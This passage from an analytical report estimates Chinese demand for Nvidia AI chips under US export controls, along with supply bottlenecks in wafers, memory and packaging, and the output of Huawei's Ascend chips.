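The reported orders for more than two million H200s were worth about $54 billion at $27,000 each. By May 2026, the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If all ten companies had the same limit, the US had approved the sale of about half the chips ordered.

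Very few of the H200s reached China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, although more companies had obtained licences by then. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in the following weeks. AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had received about that many, and that buyers had also brought in small quantities through intermediaries.

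Nvidia's own sales figure is somewhat higher. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive in November 2026, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October. She also said Nvidia was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

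At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 89,000 H200s. The number would be about 71,000 if Nvidia raised the price to cover the 25% tariff the US charges on these chips before they go to China. It would be lower still if the $2.4 billion includes networking equipment. Grunewald's estimate that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China is consistent with this, since the others could be in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border and where Beijing had told companies they could ship chips. So Chinese companies had received between 2% and 4% of the H200s they ordered.

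Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval, a figure much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's. At $27,000 each, the chips would have cost $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter. Earlier sales can't explain the difference, because deliveries had barely begun by August. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips and not yet have recorded a sale, or the number may be wrong.

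If the 600,000 chips exist, letting them into China would more than double the country's legally imported compute, which is about half a million H100e. But they shouldn't be counted in present holdings while they sit in a warehouse. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

Nvidia's forecasts don't reliably predict deliveries either. In August the company expected no data-centre revenue from China, even though it had shipped its first H200s there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion worth of them. Its forecast for the current quarter is also zero, but this time Kress has said that shipments have stopped.

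### Why orders are a poor measure of demand

The clearest case of exaggerated orders involves the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation graphics card that Nvidia can sell in China without a licence. Chinese companies want it mainly for running AI models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million for over $35 billion, and orders from all of China passed six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia expected to make at most three million worldwide in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5 to 10% of what they requested.

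The six million cards would cost about $70 billion. Under the middle budget assumptions above, Chinese companies had about $63 billion to spend on all accelerators in 2026. They could pay for the cards over more than a year, but they would also want money for other chips, so they probably did not mean to buy all six million.

Buyers have a good reason to ask for too much when a supplier divides scarce chips in proportion to orders:

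order = chips wanted ÷ share of the order the buyer expects to receive

A company that wants 50,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its order will ask for 500,000. Real demand behind the six million orders could therefore be anywhere from 600,000 cards, if every Chinese buyer reasoned this way, to the full six million, if none did. The order total alone cannot show where in that range it falls. One large buyer projected cumulative deliveries of 700,000 by the end of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, but that projection reflects supply as much as demand.

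Contracts are better evidence of demand. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that the Shenzhen-listed company Tansun Technology disclosed an agreement to buy 20,000 of the cards. Tansun warned, however, that shortages and foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

Adding up orders for different chips can also count the same demand twice. The H200 orders from early 2026 and the RTX orders from the autumn come to about $124 billion, roughly twice the estimated accelerator budget for 2026. Many companies that failed to get H200s probably ordered the RTX PRO 5500 instead.

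Prices are harder to inflate, because somebody has to pay them. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, or about four times Nvidia's price of $27,000. Some Chinese companies clearly want more H200s than they can get. But so few sell at this price that it is weak evidence of how many companies would buy at Nvidia's.

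Even a genuine order for a reduced chip doesn't show how many full-strength chips the buyer would have ordered without controls. A company training models might order more H20s than it would have bought H100s, because H20s process more slowly, while a company serving a few users at a time might need fewer.

Buyers may also reject a reduced chip. In 2025 many Chinese companies avoided the RTX 6000D, an earlier card with about the same performance as the RTX PRO 5500, because they thought it was too expensive for what it could do. Kwon reported that the card's price in China doubled as compute became scarcer. Low orders in 2025 therefore don't show that Chinese companies had enough compute. In 2026 they might have wanted fewer than six million cards if they could have bought better ones.

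### Spreading a stockpile over several years

Early buying makes purchases look too high before a ban and too low afterwards. The correction is to move each chip to the year in which the company would have bought it:

corrected purchases = deliveries − chips bought early for later years + chips bought in earlier years for this one

H20 orders in early 2025 totaled $16 billion. If that were a normal quarter's demand, Chinese companies would have been buying $64 billion of H20s a year. That would have taken almost all the money they spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

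The number of months over which to spread the order depends on how many H20s companies would have bought in an ordinary month. They received about 1.1 million in the year to January 2025, or 90,000 a month, and about 170,000 a month in the ten weeks before the ban. The rate of 90,000 is probably too low for 2025, because sales were still growing for much of 2024 and interest in AI surged in China after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. The rate of 170,000 is probably too high, since it includes the rush before the ban.

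| Assumed normal demand | Time covered by 1.3 million H20s | Implied spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 a month | 14 months | $12 billion |
| 130,000 a month | 10 months | $18 billion |
| 170,000 a month | 8 months | $23 billion |

The corrected figures fit the budgets much better. The middle estimate of Chinese companies' 2025 spending on all accelerators, including Chinese chips, was $27 billion.

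Only part of this stockpile was delivered. If normal demand was 90,000 H20s a month, companies would have received about 216,000 in the ten weeks before the ban instead of 400,000, and the other 184,000 later in 2025. The excess falls to about 90,000 if normal demand was 130,000 a month, and to almost none at 170,000. The correction is therefore at most about 28,000 H100e, which is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggled or rented chips.

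Reassigning chips from one year to another doesn't change a multi-year total that includes both years. The correction matters at the end of the period, and when comparing a single year's purchases with that year's budgets or Nvidia's output that year.

After news of the December 2024 rule restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaked almost six months early, Huawei bought a year's supply, according to IFP. Huawei could use this stockpile in chips it made later, which delayed part of the rule's effect by about a year.

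Companies that bought early also got less compute for their money. The 184,000 H20s cost $2.1 billion. At Nvidia's average worldwide prices, that sum would have bought about 62,000 H100e in fiscal 2025 but 94,000 a year later. Without the controls, buyers could have waited for newer chips.

### What the H20 money would have bought

The money spent on H20s is a better starting point than the number of chips, because it shows what companies were actually willing to pay. Suppose they had spent it on H200s instead. About 1.5 million H20s at $11,500 cost $17.2 billion, and an H200 costs about $27,000:

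$17.2 billion ÷ $27,000 = 637,000 H200s

| | H20s bought | H200s for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 637,000 |
| Processing speed (H100e) | 224,000 | 637,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth (million terabytes per second) | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Total memory (million gigabytes) | 144 | 90 |

For the same money, the H200s would have provided nearly three times as much processing speed, or 413,000 H100e more. Their total would still have been less than the 0.8 million H100e that the money would have bought at Nvidia's average price for fiscal 2026, because Blackwell chips offer more processing speed per dollar than H200s. The H200 was new in 2024, so some buyers would have chosen H100s. The same budget would have bought about 690,000 H100s at roughly $25,000 each.

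The result doesn't depend much on the exact price. An H200 would have to cost about $77,000 for the H20 to match its processing speed per dollar. All of this assumes that Nvidia could have supplied the H200s.

The comparison reverses for memory bandwidth, where the H20s together have almost twice as much as the H200s that the same money would have bought. Each H20 delivers about 4 terabytes per second and each H200 about 4.8. An H200 would have to cost less than $13,800 to match the H20's bandwidth per dollar.

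So the controls greatly reduced what this money could buy for training, but not always what it could buy for running models. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the start of the report, an H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and an H200 at about 206. Serving more users than that doesn't produce more text. The 637,000 H200s would produce more text than the 1.5 million H20s once each H200 served more than about 72 users, and nearly three times as much at full load.

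Which chip is better depends on the service. A chatbot with millions of users can group many requests together, which favours the H200. Long conversations and long chains of reasoning favour the H20, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's earlier text, and grouping requests doesn't reduce that work. Training now involves generating text too, because developers have models write practice data and attempt problems during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). IFP argued that this made the H20 more useful for developing advanced models than its processing speed suggests.

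Adding the extra 413,000 H100e to the projections based on Nvidia's share would double-count, because those projections already assume that Chinese companies would have bought full-performance chips. The calculation is more useful as a check on the projections. In fiscal 2025, Chinese companies spent roughly $13 billion on H20s, which was 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and would have bought about 470,000 H200s. That is between the projections for a 10% share (340,000 H100e) and a 20% share (680,000 H100e). Since companies spent this much on such a slow chip, a share below 10% looks too low for that year.

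### Jensen Huang's $50 billion estimate

Huang valued the Chinese market in 2025 at $50 billion. At Nvidia's average price that year, $50 billion would have bought 2.2 million H100e, compared with 1.7 million in the projection with a 20% share.

Huang had an interest in giving a high number, and he was estimating the market opportunity, not the sales that budgets and supply would allow. In May 2025 he told CNBC that the Chinese market would reach about $50 billion in two or three years, but by August he was giving the same figure for 2025.

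Other evidence for 2025 points to a lower number. With the stockpile spread over time, the H20 orders imply demand of $12 billion to $23 billion a year. Demand for better chips would have been higher, but Chinese companies spent only about $27 billion on accelerators in the middle case and $39 billion in the high case. Adding the spare cash of the three large listed platforms would have raised the middle case to about $38 billion. Nvidia had 90% of China's market before the controls, and the same share of these budgets is $24 billion to $35 billion.

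The estimate is much more believable for 2026. The H200 orders alone were worth $54 billion, though buyers may have inflated them. Similarly, 90% of the estimated $63 billion accelerator budget would be $57 billion. For 2025, $50 billion is better treated as an upper limit. Spending of $24 billion to $35 billion would have bought about 1.1 to 1.6 million H100e, if Nvidia had had enough chips to sell.

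## Whether the extra chips could have been made

Chinese companies could have received more chips only if Nvidia's suppliers had made more or if other customers had received fewer. This limit probably mattered little before 2025, even though AI chips have been scarce since 2023, because Nvidia could have made about as many full-strength chips with the factory capacity it used to make H20s for China. From 2025 on, many of the extra chips would have come out of other customers' orders.

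### Three scarce inputs

An advanced AI chip needs three things that very few companies can make:

- Advanced logic wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the processors. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced ones, according to IFP.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks of 8 or 12 memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.
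- Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory stacks through a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Almost all leading AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

The scarcest input sets the number of finished chips:

chips = min(processors, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity ÷ capacity used per chip)

The effect of an extra Chinese order depends on which input was scarcest at the time. For example, each H200 needs six memory stacks, so 600,000 stacks are enough for 100,000 chips. If TSMC can package only 80,000 chips, the other 120,000 stacks can't be used until it can package more.

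### The bottleneck in each year

| Year | Scarcest input | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | TSMC could meet only about 80% of customers' needs |
| 2024 | Packaging | By late 2024, four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output |
| 2025 | Packaging, then memory | The same four used nearly all HBM in the second half |
| 2026 | Wafers, with memory and packaging also short | Demand for 3-nanometre wafers was about three times capacity in late 2025 |

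According to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023), Nvidia's Charlie Boyle said in August 2023 that packaging was limiting production, and that Nvidia had neither misjudged demand nor run short of wafers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, agreed a month later. He gave the 80% figure and expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*. HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up* reported that demand for CoWoS had tripled within a year.

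Liu's forecast was about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. Their share then fell to 80–85% as TSMC added capacity. By then memory was becoming scarce, partly because newer chips carry much more of it.

Wafer supply limited AI chip production less than HBM or CoWoS did in those years. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the rest. TSMC's factories were busy, but an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone company. There were few such buyers to outbid for HBM or CoWoS, because AI chips use almost all of both.

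Accounts of 2026 disagree about what limited chip production. In January, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) agreed in SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, pointing to the 3-nanometre wafers needed for new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. They thought that packaging was easing. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. In July, Wei said that packaging had become so tight that it was limiting customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

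These accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match the wafers it expects to produce, since extra packaging lines would sit idle. Wafers and packaging therefore tend to run short together, and a small change can make either one the tighter constraint. Wafers still seem most likely to be the main limit in 2026, because new wafer factories take the longest to build.

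For the H200, memory is probably the more important limit. TSMC makes its processor with an older process than the 3-nanometre one, but continued H200 orders could still slow the growth of 3-nanometre capacity. TSMC is converting older lines to 3 nanometres, which H200 orders could delay, and IFP notes that the two kinds of line share 85–90% of their tools.

### Elastic and inelastic supply

Supply is elastic if extra orders lead to extra chips, and inelastic if they only take chips away from other buyers. In an invented example, factories make 1,000 chips a year under the controls. China gets 40 of them, and American buyers get three-quarters of the rest. Without the controls, Chinese companies would buy 200.

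| | With controls | Without: elastic | Without: half elastic | Without: inelastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| United States | 720 | 720 | 660 | 600 |
| Other countries | 240 | 240 | 220 | 200 |
| World total | 1,000 | 1,160 | 1,080 | 1,000 |
| US–China ratio | 18 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The shortfall is 160 chips in all three cases. With elastic supply, factories make 160 extra chips and no other buyer loses any. With inelastic supply, factories make no extra chips, so American buyers lose 120 and other countries lose 40. The US–China gap then narrows more than it does with elastic supply, because the United States loses chips while China gains them. In the half-elastic case, factories make 80 extra chips and the other 80 would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

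In IFP's scenarios for selling a cut-down Blackwell chip to China in 2026, the number of chips China buys matters more than whether Nvidia makes them on top of its planned output or takes them from it. If Chinese companies bought a number equal to 26% of planned output, American companies would acquire 4.0 times as much compute as Chinese ones if the chips were extra, or 3.3 times as much if they were not. At 45% of planned output, the ratios would be 2.4 and 1.7.

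### The capacity that H20s already used

Nvidia was already using scarce factory capacity to make chips for China while the controls were in force. The H20 contains a full-size Hopper processor with part of its circuitry switched off, six stacks of HBM and the same kind of packaging as an H100. Reducing its performance therefore saved very little capacity. IFP points out that making a weaker chip uses production resources that could have gone into a better one.

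Nvidia delivered about 1.1 million H20s in the year to January 2025. The projections for that year were 680,000 H100s and H200s if China took 20% of Nvidia's sales, or 850,000 if it took 25%. Nvidia could probably have made either number with the capacity it used for H20s, without taking chips from other customers. Some H20s may have contained processors with too many defects to sell as H100s, but H20 deliveries exceeded even the higher projection by about 250,000.

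The same applies to 2023, when the A800 and H800 took as much production capacity to make as the chips they replaced. The exception was the quarter after the October 2023 rules, when other customers evidently bought many of the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have received.

The question is harder to answer for fiscal 2026, which covers most of 2025. A 20% share would have been about 1.7 million H100e, or about 690,000 B200s. Each B200 needs eight memory stacks, so these chips would have used about 5.5 million. The roughly 400,000 H20s that Nvidia sold before the April ban used 2.4 million. The B200s would therefore have needed 3.1 million more stacks, about a tenth of what all of Nvidia's AI chips would have used that year.

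Nvidia had expected to sell roughly 900,000 more H20s in the first half of that year. Those would have needed another 5.4 million HBM stacks, so Nvidia was planning to use plenty of memory for China. A 20% share could still have left other buyers with fewer chips, because the H20 mostly used an older type of HBM, each B200 needs two large processors, and Nvidia may have used some of the freed capacity for other customers after the ban. But the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took on H20 inventory and purchase commitments shows that much of that capacity went to waste.

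Smuggled and rented chips were also part of the world's supply. If ByteDance had bought a B200 for a data centre in China instead of renting one in Malaysia, TSMC would still have made one chip. The extra manufacturing needed is therefore closer to the shortfall than to total projected purchases.

### How many American chips an H200 displaces

The January 2026 rule bars H200 exports that would displace American orders but provides no way to check whether an export would do so. IFP therefore proposed a test in March, with separate conditions for chips in stock and chips Nvidia has not yet made.

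For existing stock, a sale to China displaces an American purchase if at least one US customer would have bought the chip at the price offered to the Chinese buyer. For new production, three conditions must hold:

- The chip for China and comparable or better chips for American customers need at least one of the same inputs.
- That input is in short supply.
- The input would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

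IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s would displace American purchases. Nvidia's combined worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million of its newer Blackwell chips, which American companies seemed to prefer.

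But there was still demand for older chips. The typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 at the end of 2025. Online sellers in the United States were asking $30,000 to $34,000 for a chip that Chinese companies could reportedly get for $27,000, but some large customers could apparently buy it for as little as $17,000. Settling the question would require data on private prices and orders. A single willing American buyer is also enough to fail the test, so failing it is weak evidence of how many chips American customers would lose.

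IFP considered the evidence on new production strong. TSMC and the memory makers had sold out of all three inputs, and some customers were reportedly offering twice the normal price for wafers. Nvidia had also reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Rubin chips in March 2026, which is direct evidence that the two compete for the same factories. IFP concluded that the roughly 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made since the start of the year had probably taken capacity from American customers.

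The size of the effect follows from the memory. The H200 uses six stacks of HBM and the B200 uses eight of the same type:

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Producing 100,000 H200s for China could therefore delay about 75,000 B200s. In compute, China would gain 100,000 H100e and Nvidia's other customers would have to wait for about 170,000, a ratio of 1.7. (IFP's speed for the B200 makes it worth about 2.3 H100e, slightly less than Epoch AI's 2.5.)

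This estimate assumes that the supply of this type of memory is fixed, so IFP presents it as a maximum. It also assumes that memory is the scarcest input. If processors were the limit instead, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, because each B200 contains two processors of roughly the H200's size. The loss would then be about 1.1 times China's gain. Packaging may be less of a problem for these chips, since Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia hired another company, Amkor, to package H200s for China.

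The ratio of 1.7 applies only under the controls. It exists because the rules let China buy an older chip that makes poor use of scarce memory. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought B200s in 2025, as other buyers did, and each chip would have displaced at most one B200 elsewhere.

### How Nvidia would have divided scarce chips

If supply was inelastic, Chinese companies might have received fewer than the 200 chips assumed in the example above. Suppose American and other buyers had wanted 1,200 chips and received 960, or 80%, as TSMC's customers did in 2023. With Chinese orders for another 200, Nvidia would have had orders for 1,400 chips and only 1,000 to sell. If it had filled the same share of each order, every buyer would have received 71% of what it ordered, and China would have received 143 chips. The shortfall would then be 103 chips instead of 160.

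Nvidia has not published the rules it used to allocate its chips among customers in 2023 and 2024, but its 2023 sales show that it did not leave Chinese customers until last. Although packaging was already scarce, China kept its share of Nvidia's revenue for most of that year, and most of the chips that the large Chinese platforms had ordered for 2023 seem to have arrived.

H20 sales are even better evidence. In 2024, Nvidia sold more than a million H20s for about $11,500 each, while an H100, which contains the same kind of processor, sold for around $25,000. If packaging had strictly limited Nvidia's Hopper output, Nvidia would have given up the sale of a much more expensive chip for every H20 it made. Either Nvidia had some capacity to spare or it was willing to lose revenue to keep its Chinese customers. Either way, it would probably have been at least as willing to sell them H100s at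 full price.

Chinese buyers would probably have received about the same share of their orders as other large customers in 2023 and 2024. That share would have been well below 100% in 2023. For example, if Nvidia had filled 80% of the $5 billion of orders for 2023 and 2024 on time, Chinese buyers would have received about $4 billion of chips in those years. Many of the remaining chips would have arrived later.

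Chinese platforms' position might have weakened in 2025 and 2026. TSMC favours AI companies over phone makers when it divides its scarce 3-nanometre wafers, partly because the large AI developers have made commitments several years ahead, according to Chiam and colleagues. American cloud companies also ask TSMC directly for capacity. If Nvidia had ranked its customers in a similar way, the American hyperscalers would have been placed ahead of Chinese platforms, which had much smaller budgets. But Nvidia had a reason not to favour the hyperscalers too heavily, since Google and Amazon design chips that compete with its own.

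### Whether steady demand would have brought more factories

In a more realistic case, between the elastic and inelastic ones, suppliers respond to extra demand after a delay. The delay differs for each input. In 2023 TSMC expected to need about a year and a half to relieve the packaging shortage. A wafer factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, Wei said in remarks quoted by the industry site SemiWiki. SK Hynix and Micron are building new HBM factories but don't expect mass production in them before 2027, according to IFP.

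Higher prices can bring in some chips sooner by shifting capacity from other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that diverting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if memory and packaging were also available. Memory makers can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but they have less reason to do so now that ordinary memory has become so expensive. TSMC also avoids sudden price increases, so its scarce wafers do not necessarily go to the highest bidder.

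Suppliers might have added more capacity than this, because they plan around their customers' forecasts. Without the controls or the risk of new ones, Nvidia could have promised TSMC and the memory makers several years of Chinese orders. If it had reserved more packaging capacity in 2023, the new lines would have been running by early 2025.

TSMC's spending record suggests that it would have expanded only slightly in response to extra demand. Its capital spending averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then fell to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, even as demand for AI chips rose sharply. Spending rose to $41 billion in 2025, and in July 2026 TSMC set a budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year. In January its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because building too much would be a disaster for the company. He said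 in TSMC's July call that each customer gives an honest forecast but "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC discounts what its customers predict.

Extra Chinese demand would have added little to the demand TSMC already saw. Nvidia's orders for A800s, H800s and H20s had kept TSMC's factories busy since late 2022. If China had kept a constant 20% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, it would have bought about $10 billion more in fiscal 2025, or 9% of that revenue. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled that year, and TSMC still did not raise its 2024 spending above its earlier level, so another 9% would probably not have changed its plans much.

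Chinese demand dropped out of those plans on a large scale only after the H20 ban in April 2025. If Chinese orders had continued and TSMC had started another wafer factory then to meet them, it would have opened in 2027 at the earliest. TSMC's Wei said in January that even the much larger 2026 budget would add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027. In the meantime, the company was relying on better productivity and on converting older lines.

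TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it is now building extra 3-nanometre factories that will start production in 2027 and 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a transcript of TSMC's October call. Earlier Chinese orders might have brought forward the decision to build them by some months. TSMC also says that manufacturing tools are in short supply, which would have limited how much faster it could build.

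Supply was therefore probably close to elastic for the Chinese purchases projected for fiscal 2025, because the capacity used for H20s was available. It was probably mostly inelastic for the additional purchases projected for fiscal 2026. At a 20% share, using the elastic formula for fiscal 2025 alone raises the four-year projection from 2.7 million H100e to just under 2.9 million. With fully elastic supply, the projection would be 3.3 million.

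## Chinese-made chips in a world without the controls

The projections so far cover only American chips. Chinese developers also hold about 900,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, a number the controls both raise and lower. The controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, which gives Huawei and other Chinese designers customers they might not have had. They also deny Chinese companies chipmaking tools, memory and contract manufacturing, which limits how many chips those designers can sell.

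### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei and low estimate for Nvidia.

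Memory determines which chips Huawei can make. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's chip mix, with H100e calculated from each chip's rated speed.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
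| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia's output. The 910Cs depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 rule took full effect. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), these companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

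CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM. No Chinese company was making it in volume by late November (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*), and Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships. The memory shortage has made Huawei's chips much more expensive. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000). That is about $74,000 per H100e, nearly as much as the H20 cost by the same measure.

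Epoch AI expects CXMT to expand quickly, but calculates that Huawei would still make only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM. Huawei plans to launch a faster chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT will still need memory, so launching it early won't necessarily mean Huawei can make many more chips.

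Huawei also keeps some of its chips. Its Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e of 910Bs and 910Cs, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about a tenth of what Huawei makes in a year. Satellite images of the cooling towers suggest that three buildings began operating between June 2025 and August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The computers there now draw about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An actual H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, even with cooling included.

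### The dies from TSMC

A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's calculations. The 910B has one and the 910C has two. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. Huawei bought them through Sophgo, another Chinese company. Epoch AI reports that TSMC says it followed the rules and has stopped supplying Sophgo.

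That is enough for every Huawei chip in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese holdings. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of chips fail in packaging, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs would have needed:

(600,000 × 1 + 650,000 × 2) ÷ 0.8 = 2.4 million dies

SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer that now makes most of Huawei's chips, may therefore have contributed very little to the present stock. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the dies. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* also treats SMIC's contribution as unknown.

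Patel and colleagues are much more confident in SMIC. They estimated that it could make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, and that memory limited Huawei's production. Estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, vary just as widely. IFP cites estimates of 5 to 20% for Ascend chips, while Epoch AI estimated that SMIC's yields for this type of process were below 50%.

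The 950 is a better test because Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for it. Huawei gave it two dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for those in the 910C. Yield falls exponentially with area, so if 20% of the larger dies work, about 38% of the smaller ones should:

0.20^(400 ÷ 665) = 0.38

More of the small dies also fit on a wafer. Each wafer would give about three times as many working dies and about twice as much compute, even though a 950 is slower than a 910C. McGuire takes the lower speed as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling, but using a smaller die could also be a sensible way to get more compute from a poor process.

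Even 1.5 million chips may be too many for 2026. They would need 3 million dies, but Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for at most 1.6 million, including those already in stock. However, Epoch AI's figure matches a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's expected shipments, so Huawei may have raised its target since.

### Rated speed and usable speed

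The 910C's rated speed is about 77% of an H100's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers concluded that it performs only 60% as well as an H100. The gap is wider in large training runs, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging data and one failed machine can hold up the rest. Huawei's software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run.

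Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip, has about five times the rated speed of an Ascend 950DT. It does the work of three to five Ascends when running models and eight to ten when training a leading model. An Ascend therefore delivers only 50 to 60% of its rated performance in training, though its rating is much closer to its actual performance when running models. If that held for all Chinese-made chips, the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count would be equivalent to about 450,000 to 560,000 H100e for training.

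Large training runs on Chinese chips are still possible. Meituan, a food-delivery company, announced that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, probably on chips similar to the 910B.

### If only chip sales were free

In the main case, Chinese designers gain nothing on the supply side and face a much stronger competitor.

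IFP argues that American chip sales to China would hardly reduce sales of Chinese chips. Chinese factories can't meet demand, so American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing domestic output. IFP also expects Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips by requiring some buyers to use them.

There is good evidence of unmet demand in 2026. The 910C had sold out by August (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, up from $7.5 billion, while Chinese factories could "barely keep up" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Analysts thought there was room for both American and Chinese chips (quoted in Cao, *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*).

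But all of these buyers were choosing in a market with few Nvidia chips. What matters is whether enough demand would remain after they had bought as many Nvidia chips as they could get:

displaced sales = max(0, Chinese output − (total demand − Nvidia's sales))

Total demand should also include only chips that buyers can pay for, since money spent on Nvidia chips can't also be spent on Huawei's. In 2025, Chinese companies could have spent about $38 billion on accelerators if the three large listed platforms had used all their spare cash. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion. If the other Chinese designers together earned half as much, in line with an estimate of their volume that IFP cites, Chinese designers' total revenue from AI chips was about $11 billion.

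| Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 | Left for Chinese chips | Chinese sales displaced |
|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | $11 billion | None |
| $31 billion | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| $34 billion | $4 billion | $7 billion |

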